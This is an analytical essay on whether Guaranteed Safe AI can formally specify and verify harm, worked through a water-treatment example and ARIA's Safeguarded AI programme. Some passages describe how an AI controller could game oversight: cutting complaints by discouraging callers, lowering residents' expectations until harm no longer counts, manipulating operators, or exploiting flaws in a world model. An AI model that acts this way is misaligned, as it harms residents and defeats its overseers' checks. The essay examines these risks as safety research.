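The appendix of the GS AI paper offers a definition of harm based on work by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. Halpern also co-wrote the GS AI paper. The definition starts from a causal model, a set of variables with equations that say how each depends on others. One variable is the outcome for the person concerned. A function u gives each outcome a utility from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the modeller also supplies a *default utility* d, the normal or expected level. An event x with outcome o harms the person if two conditions hold:

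- **H1.** u(o) is less than d.
- **H2.** There is an alternative x′ such that x rather than x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′.

Suppose a storm has washed germs into the water mains. The controller has three options, each with a different result for Rosa, a resident with sensitive skin. The utility values are invented.

| Action | Result for Rosa | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Normal dose | A serious stomach infection | 0.2 |
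| Strong dose, no warning | A rash | 0.7 |
| Strong dose, with a warning | A day of using bottled water | 0.9 |

The controller gives the strong dose without a warning, and Rosa gets a rash. H2 holds because a warning would have led to a better outcome, so the verdict depends on H1. If the company has always warned residents, they can expect a warning, and the modeller might set d at 0.85. Since 0.7 is less than 0.85, the controller harmed Rosa. If no water company in the region sends warnings, the modeller might set d at 0.6, so the controller did not harm her, even though the chlorine, the rash and the utilities are the same.

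Beckers and colleagues make the same point with two stories about Batman. In one, he thinks of giving Robin some golf clubs but keeps them. In the other, he thinks of tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The stories have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities. Yet many Americans would say that Batman harmed the waiter, whose income depends on tips, while few people would say that he harmed Robin. Beckers and colleagues get these verdicts by choosing different defaults. They give no general method for choosing defaults and regard this flexibility as a merit. For instance, two people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may disagree only about the default.

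This is a good defence of the definition as a way to analyse disputes, but a verifier needs a value of d before it can start. No instrument at the plant measures d, because d represents what residents are entitled to expect. A bad choice of d can also make the proof worthless. If d is 0, no utility is below it, H1 never holds, and every controller passes.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that people should assess alignment against a target they fixed in advance, because intentions are easy to reconstruct afterwards. The same advice applies to d, since a company that chose the number after Rosa's rash would have an obvious reason to prefer 0.6.

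### Which alternatives count

The verdict also depends on which actions the model includes. The GS AI appendix uses a simplified account of causation, on which x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′ if o′ would have happened under x′. Suppose the modeller leaves out the option of sending a warning. With the normal dose, Rosa would have caught the infection, which is worse than a rash, so H2 fails and the strong dose did no harm, whatever the value of d.

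The full definition gives a different answer because it lets us hold some variables at their actual values while changing the action. Rosa did not actually catch an infection. If we hold that fixed and switch to the normal dose, she has neither a rash nor an infection, and her utility is 1. So the strong dose caused a rash rather than good health, and it harmed her if d is above 0.7.

Beckers and colleagues add a third condition for *strict harm*, that the person would not really have been worse off under the alternative. With only two actions in the model, Rosa would have been worse off, so the company can admit the harm and argue that it was justified. If Rosa's lawyer puts the warning back into the model, the harm becomes strict. The definition makes clear that the two sides disagree about which actions the controller should have had, but it doesn't settle that question.

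The simplified account gives a plainly wrong answer in another of Beckers and colleagues' examples. A military drone targets rebels who are about to kill the people in a nearby refugee camp, but bombs the refugees by mistake. The refugees would have died anyway, so on the simplified account the drone did not harm them. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the real definition of causation is more complicated and call their version a starting point.

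Rival definitions also need a baseline. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), compare an agent's action with a default action. Beckers and colleagues object that this definition finds no harm when a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, because the doctor took the default action. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues object in turn that the default-utility definition classes some actions as harmful that intuitively are not.

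Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, a separate paper with a similar title, found that comparing several actions by harm can produce a cycle. In their example of three tuberculosis treatments, B is less harmful than A, and C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. A controller that looked for the least harmful option by comparing pairs could keep switching between treatments without settling on one. They prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which avoids the cycle. However, this ranking may favour a treatment that injures a few people if it helps enough others, and many people want a rule against harm to prevent that.

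Bengio and colleagues avoid defining harm for their Predictor by having the designer name a harmful event. The guardrail compares the probability of that event if the system releases a prediction with its probability if the system withholds one, which makes withholding the default. They accept that a different analysis is needed where doing nothing carries its own risk, as at a plant that has to disinfect water.

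### Construct validity

Nobody can directly observe that a rash has a utility of 0.7. Social scientists have faced a similar problem for decades with abstract quantities such as poverty, which they call *constructs*. *Construct validity* is their term for how well a measurement captures a construct. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued that designers of computer systems should use social scientists' methods.

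Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide the work into four levels. For harm from the plant's water, these might be:

1. The *background concept* is everything that residents, doctors and lawyers mean by harm from tap water.
2. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition, such as "an illness or injury that lasts more than a day and that the water caused".
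3. The *measurement instrument* is a procedure, such as counting visits to the local clinic with certain diagnoses.
4. The *measurements* are the results, such as 14 visits this month.

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) uses almost the same levels and treats validity problems as slippage between them. The definition above leaves out anxiety about the water, so some of the background concept is lost at the second level. The clinic count leaves out people who can't take time off work to see a doctor, so more is lost at the third level. A receptionist who enters the wrong diagnosis adds an error at the fourth.

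Jacobs and Wallach describe several ways to test an instrument. To test *convergent validity*, the town could send a nurse to 200 homes and compare the nurse's findings with the clinic's. For *discriminant validity*, it could check that the count stays flat during a flu epidemic unrelated to the water. *Predictive validity* would require the count to rise after a known contamination. *Consequential validity* concerns what happens once people act on the numbers, for example if the clinic records fewer cases because the company threatens to sue.

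This is probably the best available counterpart to calibration for social terms. Like a designation, the second level describes how to recognise the thing, in words that residents can dispute without training in statistics. The third level adds a procedure whose faults people can study. If the nurse's visits suggest that the clinic misses a third of cases, the modeller can allow for a true number up to twice the count, much as the proof allowed for a probe error of 0.2 mg/L.

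But there is no known quantity of harm to test the procedure against. The nurse and the clinic may both miss residents who distrust officials, which would make their agreement misleading. *Position* (2025), a later version of Wallach and colleagues' paper, describes the concepts involved as often contested. If residents disagree about whether anxiety is a harm, better counting at the clinic won't resolve the disagreement.

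### Must a specification of harm be incomplete?

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept like harm is necessarily incomplete. The argument uses information theory. Let O be the truth about harm in a given case (here O has nothing to do with the set of observations in Definition B.1), and let I be the specification's verdict. The entropy H(O) is the average uncertainty about O, in bits. The mutual information I(O; I) is how much of that uncertainty the verdict removes. Young's theorem states that if H(O) > 0, then

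I(O; I) < H(O).

Young gives no proof in the three-page paper but says that the result follows from the externality of O and the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. That theorem allows I(O; I) to equal H(O), so externality has to rule equality out. Since I(O; I) is H(O) minus the uncertainty about O that remains after the verdict, the two are equal exactly when the verdict settles every case, and assuming that it can't do so amounts to assuming the conclusion.

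An outcome can be external and uncertain without any information about it being lost. If someone tosses a fair coin in the street and a perfect camera reports the result, H(O) and I(O; I) are both 1 bit. Entropy doesn't measure ambiguity, so it would not help Young to reply that a coin toss is unambiguous. Entropy can be high when cases are hard to predict, even if everybody would agree about each one. Young suggests estimating the entropy of harm from how much people disagree about moral examples. That estimate would come closer to measuring ambiguity, but such disagreement is a different quantity from uncertainty about the facts.

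Mutual information is also a poor guide to safety. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of alignment quality, but a specification that swapped the labels "harmful" and "safe" would get a perfect score of 1, because renaming doesn't change mutual information. A cautious specification that forbids every harmful action can score much lower. If one action in ten is harmful and the specification forbids two in ten, H(O) is about 0.47 bits and I(O; I) about 0.27, so the ratio is only 0.57.

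Young's conclusion is still plausible for simpler reasons. People disagree about harm, and no finite text anticipates every case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) drew a similar conclusion from economics. A complete contract would specify what to do in every state of the world. People can't write one, so they rely on outside structures such as law and custom to fill the gaps. *The Specification Trap* (2025) attributes the weakness to fixing a specification permanently, and doesn't claim that specifications are useless. The town could reduce this weakness by reviewing the definition of harm whenever the controller's certificate comes up for renewal.

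Young's remedy is to limit what machines can physically do, as a circuit breaker limits current whatever the software does. The plant could install a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose. Engineers would still need a definition of harm to choose the pump's size, even though the pump would work without one.

### People who might do anything

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and note that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They propose instead to model each person nondeterministically, as having a set of possible behaviours.

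This can work well where physics limits what people do. Nobody can run faster than about 12.5 metres a second, so if reliable sensors show that the pump enclosure is empty and nobody is within 25 metres, the enclosure will stay empty for two seconds, which may be long enough to lock the door. The proof doesn't need to model why a worker might want to go in.

This approach works less well for the operator who authorises cleaning doses. If the model allows the operator to approve anything, the proof succeeds only when every dose the controller can request is safe, which makes the operator's approval unnecessary to the proof. To count the operator as a safeguard, the modeller has to exclude some behaviours, for instance by assuming that operators refuse at least 95 per cent of dangerous requests. Somebody has to test whether that assumption holds for tired operators at night.

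In the public discussion of Ammann's defence of GS AI, one commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. The question was pointed because Ammann had said that GS AI is meant for systems that might be able to model and exploit people's psychology. A model in which people may do anything is an easy over-approximation, but a useless one. Specifying that the system must not exploit people is harder, because a list of everything the operator might do doesn't show which of those actions would result from manipulation. The term "manipulated" would need its own binding.

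Ammann's defence includes a way to limit manipulation. The verifier could require proof that the AI system's answer is correct and that it is the only correct answer. The system could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. This could suit a request for the lowest dose that meets the specification, to the nearest tenth of a milligram, but not a conversation with a resident.

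Ammann does not expect GS AI to produce safe chatbots, because she thinks natural language is too open for a formal safety specification. She also thinks GS AI is less suitable where the outcome depends on individual people, unless something like the law of large numbers evens out their actions. Water demand can even out in this way. If each of 10,000 homes in a town independently has a 5 per cent chance of running a tap, the number of running taps is almost always between 435 and 565. But the homes stop being independent at half-time in a televised football match, or if an AI system sends them all the same message. The averages are therefore least reliable when the system can influence the whole town at once.

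### Proxies and changing expectations

Since harm is hard to measure, the company might reward the controller for reducing complaints. Complaints could be a fair proxy for water quality at first, but most are about taste, and water with less chlorine tastes better. A controller that cuts the dose will get fewer complaints while more germs survive, and residents who fall ill may blame food rather than the water.

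Edelman and colleagues describe a longer chain of proxies in social media. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score for the recommendation system, then a count of daily active users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for investors. A system that maximises engagement may keep people scrolling compulsively, which raises the score just as connection does.

To exploit a faulty detector, a controller has to find conditions in which the detector makes mistakes. With a social proxy, it may also be able to change the behaviour of the people who produce the data. If the plant's controller also ran the complaints line, it could reduce the number of complaints by making callers wait longer. Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications to have a limit that a system can fully satisfy, so that optimisation stops there. A target of at most 20 complaints a month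 is safer in this respect than one of as few as possible, but the limit helps only if improving the water is an easier way to reach 20 than discouraging callers.

People also change without anyone trying to influence them. An operator who sees one authorisation request a month may read it carefully, while one who sees forty a day may approve them out of habit. Adding more checks could make each check weaker, and a refusal rate measured before the change would no longer be a good estimate of the rate after it.

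The default utility can change too. In a variation on the golf-club story, Robin has caddied for Batman for years and received new clubs at the start of every season. Beckers and colleagues find it plausible that Batman then harms Robin by keeping the clubs. By the same reasoning, d rises when the plant always sends warnings, because residents come to expect them. If the plant stops sending them for long enough, d may fall until a rash like Rosa's no longer counts as harm. A controller could therefore lower people's expectations first, so that its actions no longer meet the definition of harm.

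The modeller could prevent this by fixing d before the controller starts work, but then d would also stay the same when there were good reasons to expect more. Edelman and colleagues want models of value to distinguish changes that people would endorse on reflection from changes caused by manipulation or outside pressure. That is the right distinction for deciding when to update d, but applying it requires someone to judge what residents would think after reflection, which is another fact that no sensor measures.

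### ARIA's sociotechnical teams

In *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), its programme thesis, ARIA moved research on these social questions into the part of the programme that builds shared tools, and described it as necessary scaffolding for successful applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six teams working on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of organisations that develop advanced AI, verification that protects privacy, ways to combine people's safety preferences, and public deliberation about specifications. ARIA wanted the teams to help make the technology governable through representative collective decision-making.

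The project on combining preferences has produced a mathematical account of collective consent. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask each voter to give every option a utility and say which options they accept, then work out which options society should consent to. They give three reasons for withholding consent: too few people accept the option, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

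The *disapproval veto core* is a proposed rule for protecting minorities. Among n voters, a group of s can block an option if none of them accepts it and all of them prefer more than a 1 − s/n share of the options to it.

Suppose ten households vote on five dosing plans. Seven accept plan E, but the other three, which each have a dialysis patient at home, rank it last. A simple majority would approve it. Under the veto rule, three households can block E if they all prefer more than 70 per cent of the plans to it. These three prefer the other four plans, or 80 per cent, so they block it. Two households could not block it, because they would need to prefer more than 80 per cent.

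Dong and colleagues tested such rules on five datasets, including political elections and moral decisions. Rules that lacked one of the three protections in theory also violated it in the data. Their method could also help a town choose the default utility, since the options can be points on a continuous scale, such as values of d from 0 to 1. The choice would then have some democratic backing, and the town could see who had blocked the values that lost. But the method takes each person's reported acceptance as given. If a landlord filled in the forms for a whole building, the mathematics would still be correct, but the landlord's wishes would count as those of all the tenants.

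Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, who lead the team on formal models of society, co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* with colleagues. The paper proposes *thick models of value*, which would record why people care about something and how their values support one another, as well as which options they prefer. In one example, a user asks for help with health, and an AI assistant finds out that the user wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. The paper describes these models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The assistant in the example settles what "health" means by asking the person who used the word, which is practical for one user but harder for a town whose residents mean different things by it.

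## Whether the whole difficulty lies in the link to the world

When residents mean different things by "health", no world model can settle who is right. Some critics of GS AI see a problem with every term that refers to something outside the computer, including "pressure" and "chlorine". They accept that formal verification works for software, but doubt that anyone can prove much about the physical world.

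### A Mars lander and four levels

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs work on systems of symbols and not on the world. His objection about simulating whole human bodies was part of that argument. Smith made much the same argument in 1985, but Dickson adds evidence from recent engineering.

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify that the lander's software would not fail because of flaws in its own code. They had no proof about the physical landing, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk in place.

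Dickson's other main example is self-driving cars, which rely heavily on AI and put lives at risk. Developers use formal verification to check properties of the models inside the car, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Dickson argues that such proofs would be extremely valuable, so if they were at all practical, examples would come to mind immediately.

Dickson's evidence doesn't show whether the proofs are missing because nobody can build a good enough model of a road or because they were too expensive. The ACAS X proof is a partial exception, since it concerns aircraft in flight, but it covers only aircraft that follow the system's advice. The Mars figures even make verification look worthwhile. If half of all missions fail and software causes a fifth of the failures, eliminating the software failures would cut the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

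Hatfield-Dodds, who complained that a world model has "just moved it around a bit", distinguishes four levels: property, specification, implementation and reality. At the plant, a *property* might be that chlorine at the tap never exceeds the limit. The *specification* describes what the controller does, and the *implementation* is the code that does it. Hatfield-Dodds sees a substantial difficulty in each of the three gaps between these levels, only the last of which is between the software and the world. Another objection is that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully.

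So neither critic places the whole difficulty in the link to the world. But someone who combined their arguments might, and the reasoning would go like this:

1. A guarantee about the world is no stronger than its weakest link.
2. Proving that a system meets its specification, relative to a model, is tractable or soon will be.
3. Nobody has a formal method for showing that a model's terms and predictions match the world.
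4. So the whole difficulty of GS AI lies in the link between the model and the world.

### The weakest link

Suppose the plant's engineers are 99.9 per cent sure of the proof, 98 per cent sure that the specification captures what the town wants, and 90 per cent sure that the model matches the plant. Their confidence in the whole guarantee can't exceed 90 per cent. If the three kinds of error are independent, it is about 88 per cent, and a perfect proof would raise it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In this sense, the claim about the weakest link is correct.

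However, the claim applies only to the guarantee, not to the town's overall safety. If the model is wrong, a monitor and a fallback may still protect people.

The weakest link also matters more when someone is looking for it. A Mars lander has no opponent, so removing its software failures doesn't change its other risks. An attacker who can't break the plant's software may bribe a technician instead, in which case the proof prevents much less harm. A controller that searches for plans can also end up exploiting whichever part of the model is wrong, as with the still water in the pipes. The critics' first premise therefore matters most for the powerful AI systems that GS AI is meant to contain.

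### The falling price of proof

Proofs about software used to take years of expert work. ARIA's May 2026 call for cybersecurity projects gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years.

In 2026 AI made this kind of work much faster. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year, £1 million grant for a project on Fermat's Last Theorem that included writing a proof in Lean, a language for mathematics and programs that lets a computer check each step. Buzzard had promised only to reduce the theorem to results from the 1980s, but Anthropic's AI produced a complete proof in 11 days. The proof is more than 13.4 million lines long and passed Buzzard's checks, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog. Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than £1 million on it.

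People outside the large AI companies can do this too. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes learning Lean in about ten hours of classes, with little programming experience. In early 2026 Taylor and a colleague used AI to put two of their papers into Lean within a month, but the work was still hard and the code was poor. By November the work had become much easier, and more than a dozen mathematicians in Taylor's community had verified their papers. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, agree that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but warn that rushing to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

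Software has also benefited. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean and proved it correct. The theorem is that compressing any data smaller than about a billion bytes, at any setting, and then decompressing it returns the original. Users of zlib need this property, but a program that left the data uncompressed would also have it.

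The critics' second premise therefore looks much stronger than it did in 2024, at least for mathematics and software. But a proof that is easy to produce is still useful only to people who know what it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't said that it did. The post also gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because the theorem concerns positive whole numbers, while Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

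Some statements are too long for anyone to check quickly. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. By far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it.

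That is reasonable evidence for a theorem that mathematicians already believe, since a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false and impossible to prove. It is much weaker evidence for a safety specification, where a mistake often makes the statement easier to prove. One example is the sorting specification that a program could meet by returning an empty list. Matching a formal statement to its intended meaning can therefore be hard even when the statement doesn't refer to pipes or people, which counts against the view that the whole difficulty lies in the link to the world.

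### Why better models are harder to verify

Proving things about detailed models of physical systems remains hard. Suppose the plant's model tracks ten quantities, such as flow, temperature and the chlorine level in several pipes, and the verifier divides each into 100 levels. The model then has 100¹⁰ states. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all.

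Verifiers therefore try to avoid checking states one at a time. One method uses a *barrier certificate*, a function that gives every state a number and has three properties:

- The number is at or below some threshold in every starting state.
- No step that the model allows can take it from at or below the threshold to above it.
- It is above the threshold in every dangerous state.

If such a function exists, the system can never get from a starting state to a dangerous one. In the plant's simplest model, the chlorine level itself is such a function, with a threshold of 3 mg/L. A suitable function may be very hard to find when ten quantities affect one another. An AI can do the search without being trusted, because the checker only has to confirm that the function has the three properties.

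In its May 2026 programme thesis, ARIA hopes to train neural networks to act as certificates of this general kind. It accepts that it may not be tractable to find an ordinary closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. ARIA's cybersecurity call notes that researchers often lack a formal description to start from even for computer hardware. Manufacturers typically specify a processor's behaviour in hundreds of pages of prose, and people find the ambiguities when two implementations behave differently.

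This complicates the critics' case because engineers can often trade one difficulty for the other. Adding temperature, the age of the pipes and the booster station to the model improves its predictions but makes the proof harder. So part of the apparent problem with the link to the world comes from limits on verification, since a model simple enough to verify easily may leave out details it needs to predict well. Easier proofs would reduce that part of the problem, but they wouldn't correct a variable that stands for the wrong pipe.

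### Whether evidence short of proof is enough

The third premise, that nobody has a formal method for linking a model to the world, is true. Smith's argument already implied it, since a proof relates only formal objects. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a task without a formal method can still be easy. A technician can find out in an afternoon which pipe the analyser is on, while a proof about ten interacting quantities might take years. Other links are harder to establish, since no technician can find out what residents are entitled to expect from their water company.

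Dickson thinks that evidence of this kind gives estimates, not guarantees, and that most proponents of GS AI hope for failure rates of effectively zero. Ammann replied in 2025 that this is a false choice, because a guarantee can be probabilistic and include uncertainty about the world. She is right about the framework, since the verifier in Definition B.1 returns a range of probabilities. But Dickson's complaint is fair when people say "provably safe" without stating the conditions. If the engineers are only 98 per cent sure that "tap_chlorine" stands for chlorine at the tap, they can't honestly promise the town more than 98 per cent based on the proof, even if the verifier returns 99.99 per cent. In the public discussion of Ammann's defence, one person who works on GS AI thought "guaranteed" was a misnomer if the approach is only one imperfect layer of protection among several.

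Whether 98 per cent is enough depends on what happens in the other 2 per cent. It may be enough if the failure is a slightly high dose that staff would notice within hours, but it would not be for an AI system whose first failure could be a catastrophe, and engineers could not learn to do better from a series of such failures.

### Three replies to the critics

In her main reply, Ammann repeats the GS AI paper's point that a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. She also doubts that GS AI needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches, except perhaps a full solution to aligning AI with human values.

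This doesn't fully answer Hatfield-Dodds, who would rather list the threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem. Such a list also states assumptions, and it takes far less work than a formal model. A formal model adds a way to check whether the assumptions are sufficient. In Jackson's lift, for example, someone writing the proof would have got stuck without the assumption that the sensor is off when the car is elsewhere in the shaft. A proof attempt would not have revealed the booster station, because the model had no term for it, but someone listing threats might well have asked who else adds chlorine. Engineers therefore have good reason to do both.

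Omohundro replies that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify rather than accept them as they are. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that make circuits predictable. The plant's engineers could put a probe at the end of the network, fit a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose and lock every other point where someone could add chlorine. Each change would remove an assumption or make one easier to check. There is some evidence that this works in practice. According to ARIA, vehicles with formally verified software components, including a helicopter that carries a crew, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in HACMS, a US defence research programme.

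Dickson asked how anyone can know that the machine in front of them matches the verified design. It might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door, and a customer who uses an AI system over the internet can't inspect it at all. This is also a binding problem, but the term in doubt is "the controller" rather than "chlorine". Ammann suggests using tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. ARIA's 2026 thesis treats the problem as an open challenge. Good design also has limits, because designers can't control the weather or the residents.

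Another reply, from a supporter in the same discussion, was that if every module and every connection between modules has its own guarantee, any remaining error must lie between the world and the model or between the world and the specification. This would help investigators after an accident at the plant. If the tap water reached 5 mg/L despite a valid proof, they could skip the verified code and start with the pipes, the probes and the wording of the rule. But the errors there could still be large, and the supporter comes close to accepting the critics' conclusion by deliberately leaving all the remaining error outside the proof.

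### Whether testing avoids the problem

Engineers could avoid the difficulty of linking a model to the world by testing the real system instead, but ARIA's original programme thesis, from 2024, argues against relying on this. To evaluate an AI model, testers ask it a finite set of questions and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. They can be confident that any problem they find exists, but if they find none, they have learned little about what happens when users ask other things or build the AI model into larger systems. Expert attackers can think of attacks that a fixed list of questions would miss, but their work is hard to scale up and they can't try everything either.

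ARIA preferred a guarantee that covers every case in a stated family. In symbols, I is a set of plausible starting conditions, and the aim is to prove that

for every C in I, the probability of an unsafe outcome given C is at most p.

The guarantee can cover an infinite set of conditions I, which no test could do. But it protects the town only if the real conditions belong to I, just as the tests protect the town only if their questions resemble what users will ask. Neither method can prove its own assumption about the world, so people have to judge whether it holds.

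Testers also need to recognise an unsafe outcome. This is easy for chlorine, because a technician can measure it in water from a kitchen tap without a model. That is an advantage of testing, and it means a test at the right tap can reveal the booster station even if nobody had thought of it. Harm is much harder to recognise. Testers need a definition or a judge to decide whether a rash or a misleading answer counts, just as people who write a formal specification do.

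The main weakness of testing is that its results may not hold under new conditions. Three months of summer samples would be weak evidence about January, so testing has its own form of the link problem. A proof that allows for any survival rate from 0.8 to 0.95 covers both seasons, as long as the range is right and the variable stands for chlorine at the tap. It also covers thousands of combinations of conditions that nobody has time to test. But testing provides some of the evidence the proof needs, since sampling at the tap is a good way to check what the variable stands for.

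### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's programme could have tested these arguments in practice. Its original thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI meant to understand the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. Human experts would audit the world models. One aim was to refute the claim that nobody can write a formal definition of safety for systems that act in the physical world.

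The thesis included a sample specification that the probability of the controller harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below one in 10,000. The modellers would have had to define "harmed" in the same language as the physical equations. The comparison with doing nothing would also let the water plant's controller pass without ever disinfecting the water, because nobody would be worse off than if it had done nothing.

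ARIA chose its early applications partly for how well people already understood them. It looked for domains that had a solid scientific consensus, could be measured in detail and were not too sensitive to small differences in starting conditions. The remaining difficulty should be something like a large number of moving parts. Electricity grids and supply chains were among the candidates. These were sensible criteria for a first demonstration, but they selected domains where linking a model to the world was likely to be relatively easy, so success would have been weak evidence about harder domains.

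In April 2025 nine research teams had funding to work on safety-critical applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why the programme decided that November that it would no longer fund a dedicated team to train specialised AI for this work. AI had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the team into tools for modelling and verification.

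ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems, and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus. First-round projects could continue to their scheduled end. On the programme page, ARIA again gives the speed of AI progress as the reason, and says the programme had wrongly expected that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The programme now backs eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Ammann, one of the main defenders of GS AI against its critics, has succeeded Dalrymple as director.

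ARIA based these decisions on the pace of AI, the growing number of capable attackers and the faster feedback in information technology, so they are not an admission that world models had failed. But the cancelled round would probably have been the programme's best test of the link to the physical world, so the critics' main doubt remains largely untested in the programme. An earlier project on pharmaceutical supply chains does show where the content of such a model comes from. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry while building its mathematical models.

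The choice of cybersecurity also fits the view that the link is much easier to make inside a computer. ARIA's call argues that defenders can gain the advantage in what it calls "pure cyber", attacks that consist of sending bits through wires, where the ways to attack are limited and can in principle be described completely. The definition leaves out attacks that trick staff, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or use physical signals such as a chip's power consumption. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. As with the software on a Mars lander, a perfect defence against these attacks would be very valuable but would still leave most of the losses possible.

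Even there, ARIA doesn't rely on proof alone. The call warns that a specification may be incomplete and that its assumptions may fail in use. Teams therefore work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a system, one week for an independent team to try to break it, and a final week for review. The 2026 thesis predicts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. This is close to what the critics say, but ARIA treats it as a reason to build better tools for examining assumptions.

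ARIA's work still extends to the physical world. Its funded projects include active research on world models, and the aims of its theory work still include sound over-approximation. The 2026 thesis lists water and wastewater operations among possible later applications. For complex scientific models, such as those of climate and epidemics, it suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, much as Smith recommended in 1985. The programme ends in late 2027, and in May 2026 ARIA had not decided whether to open another round for applications before then.
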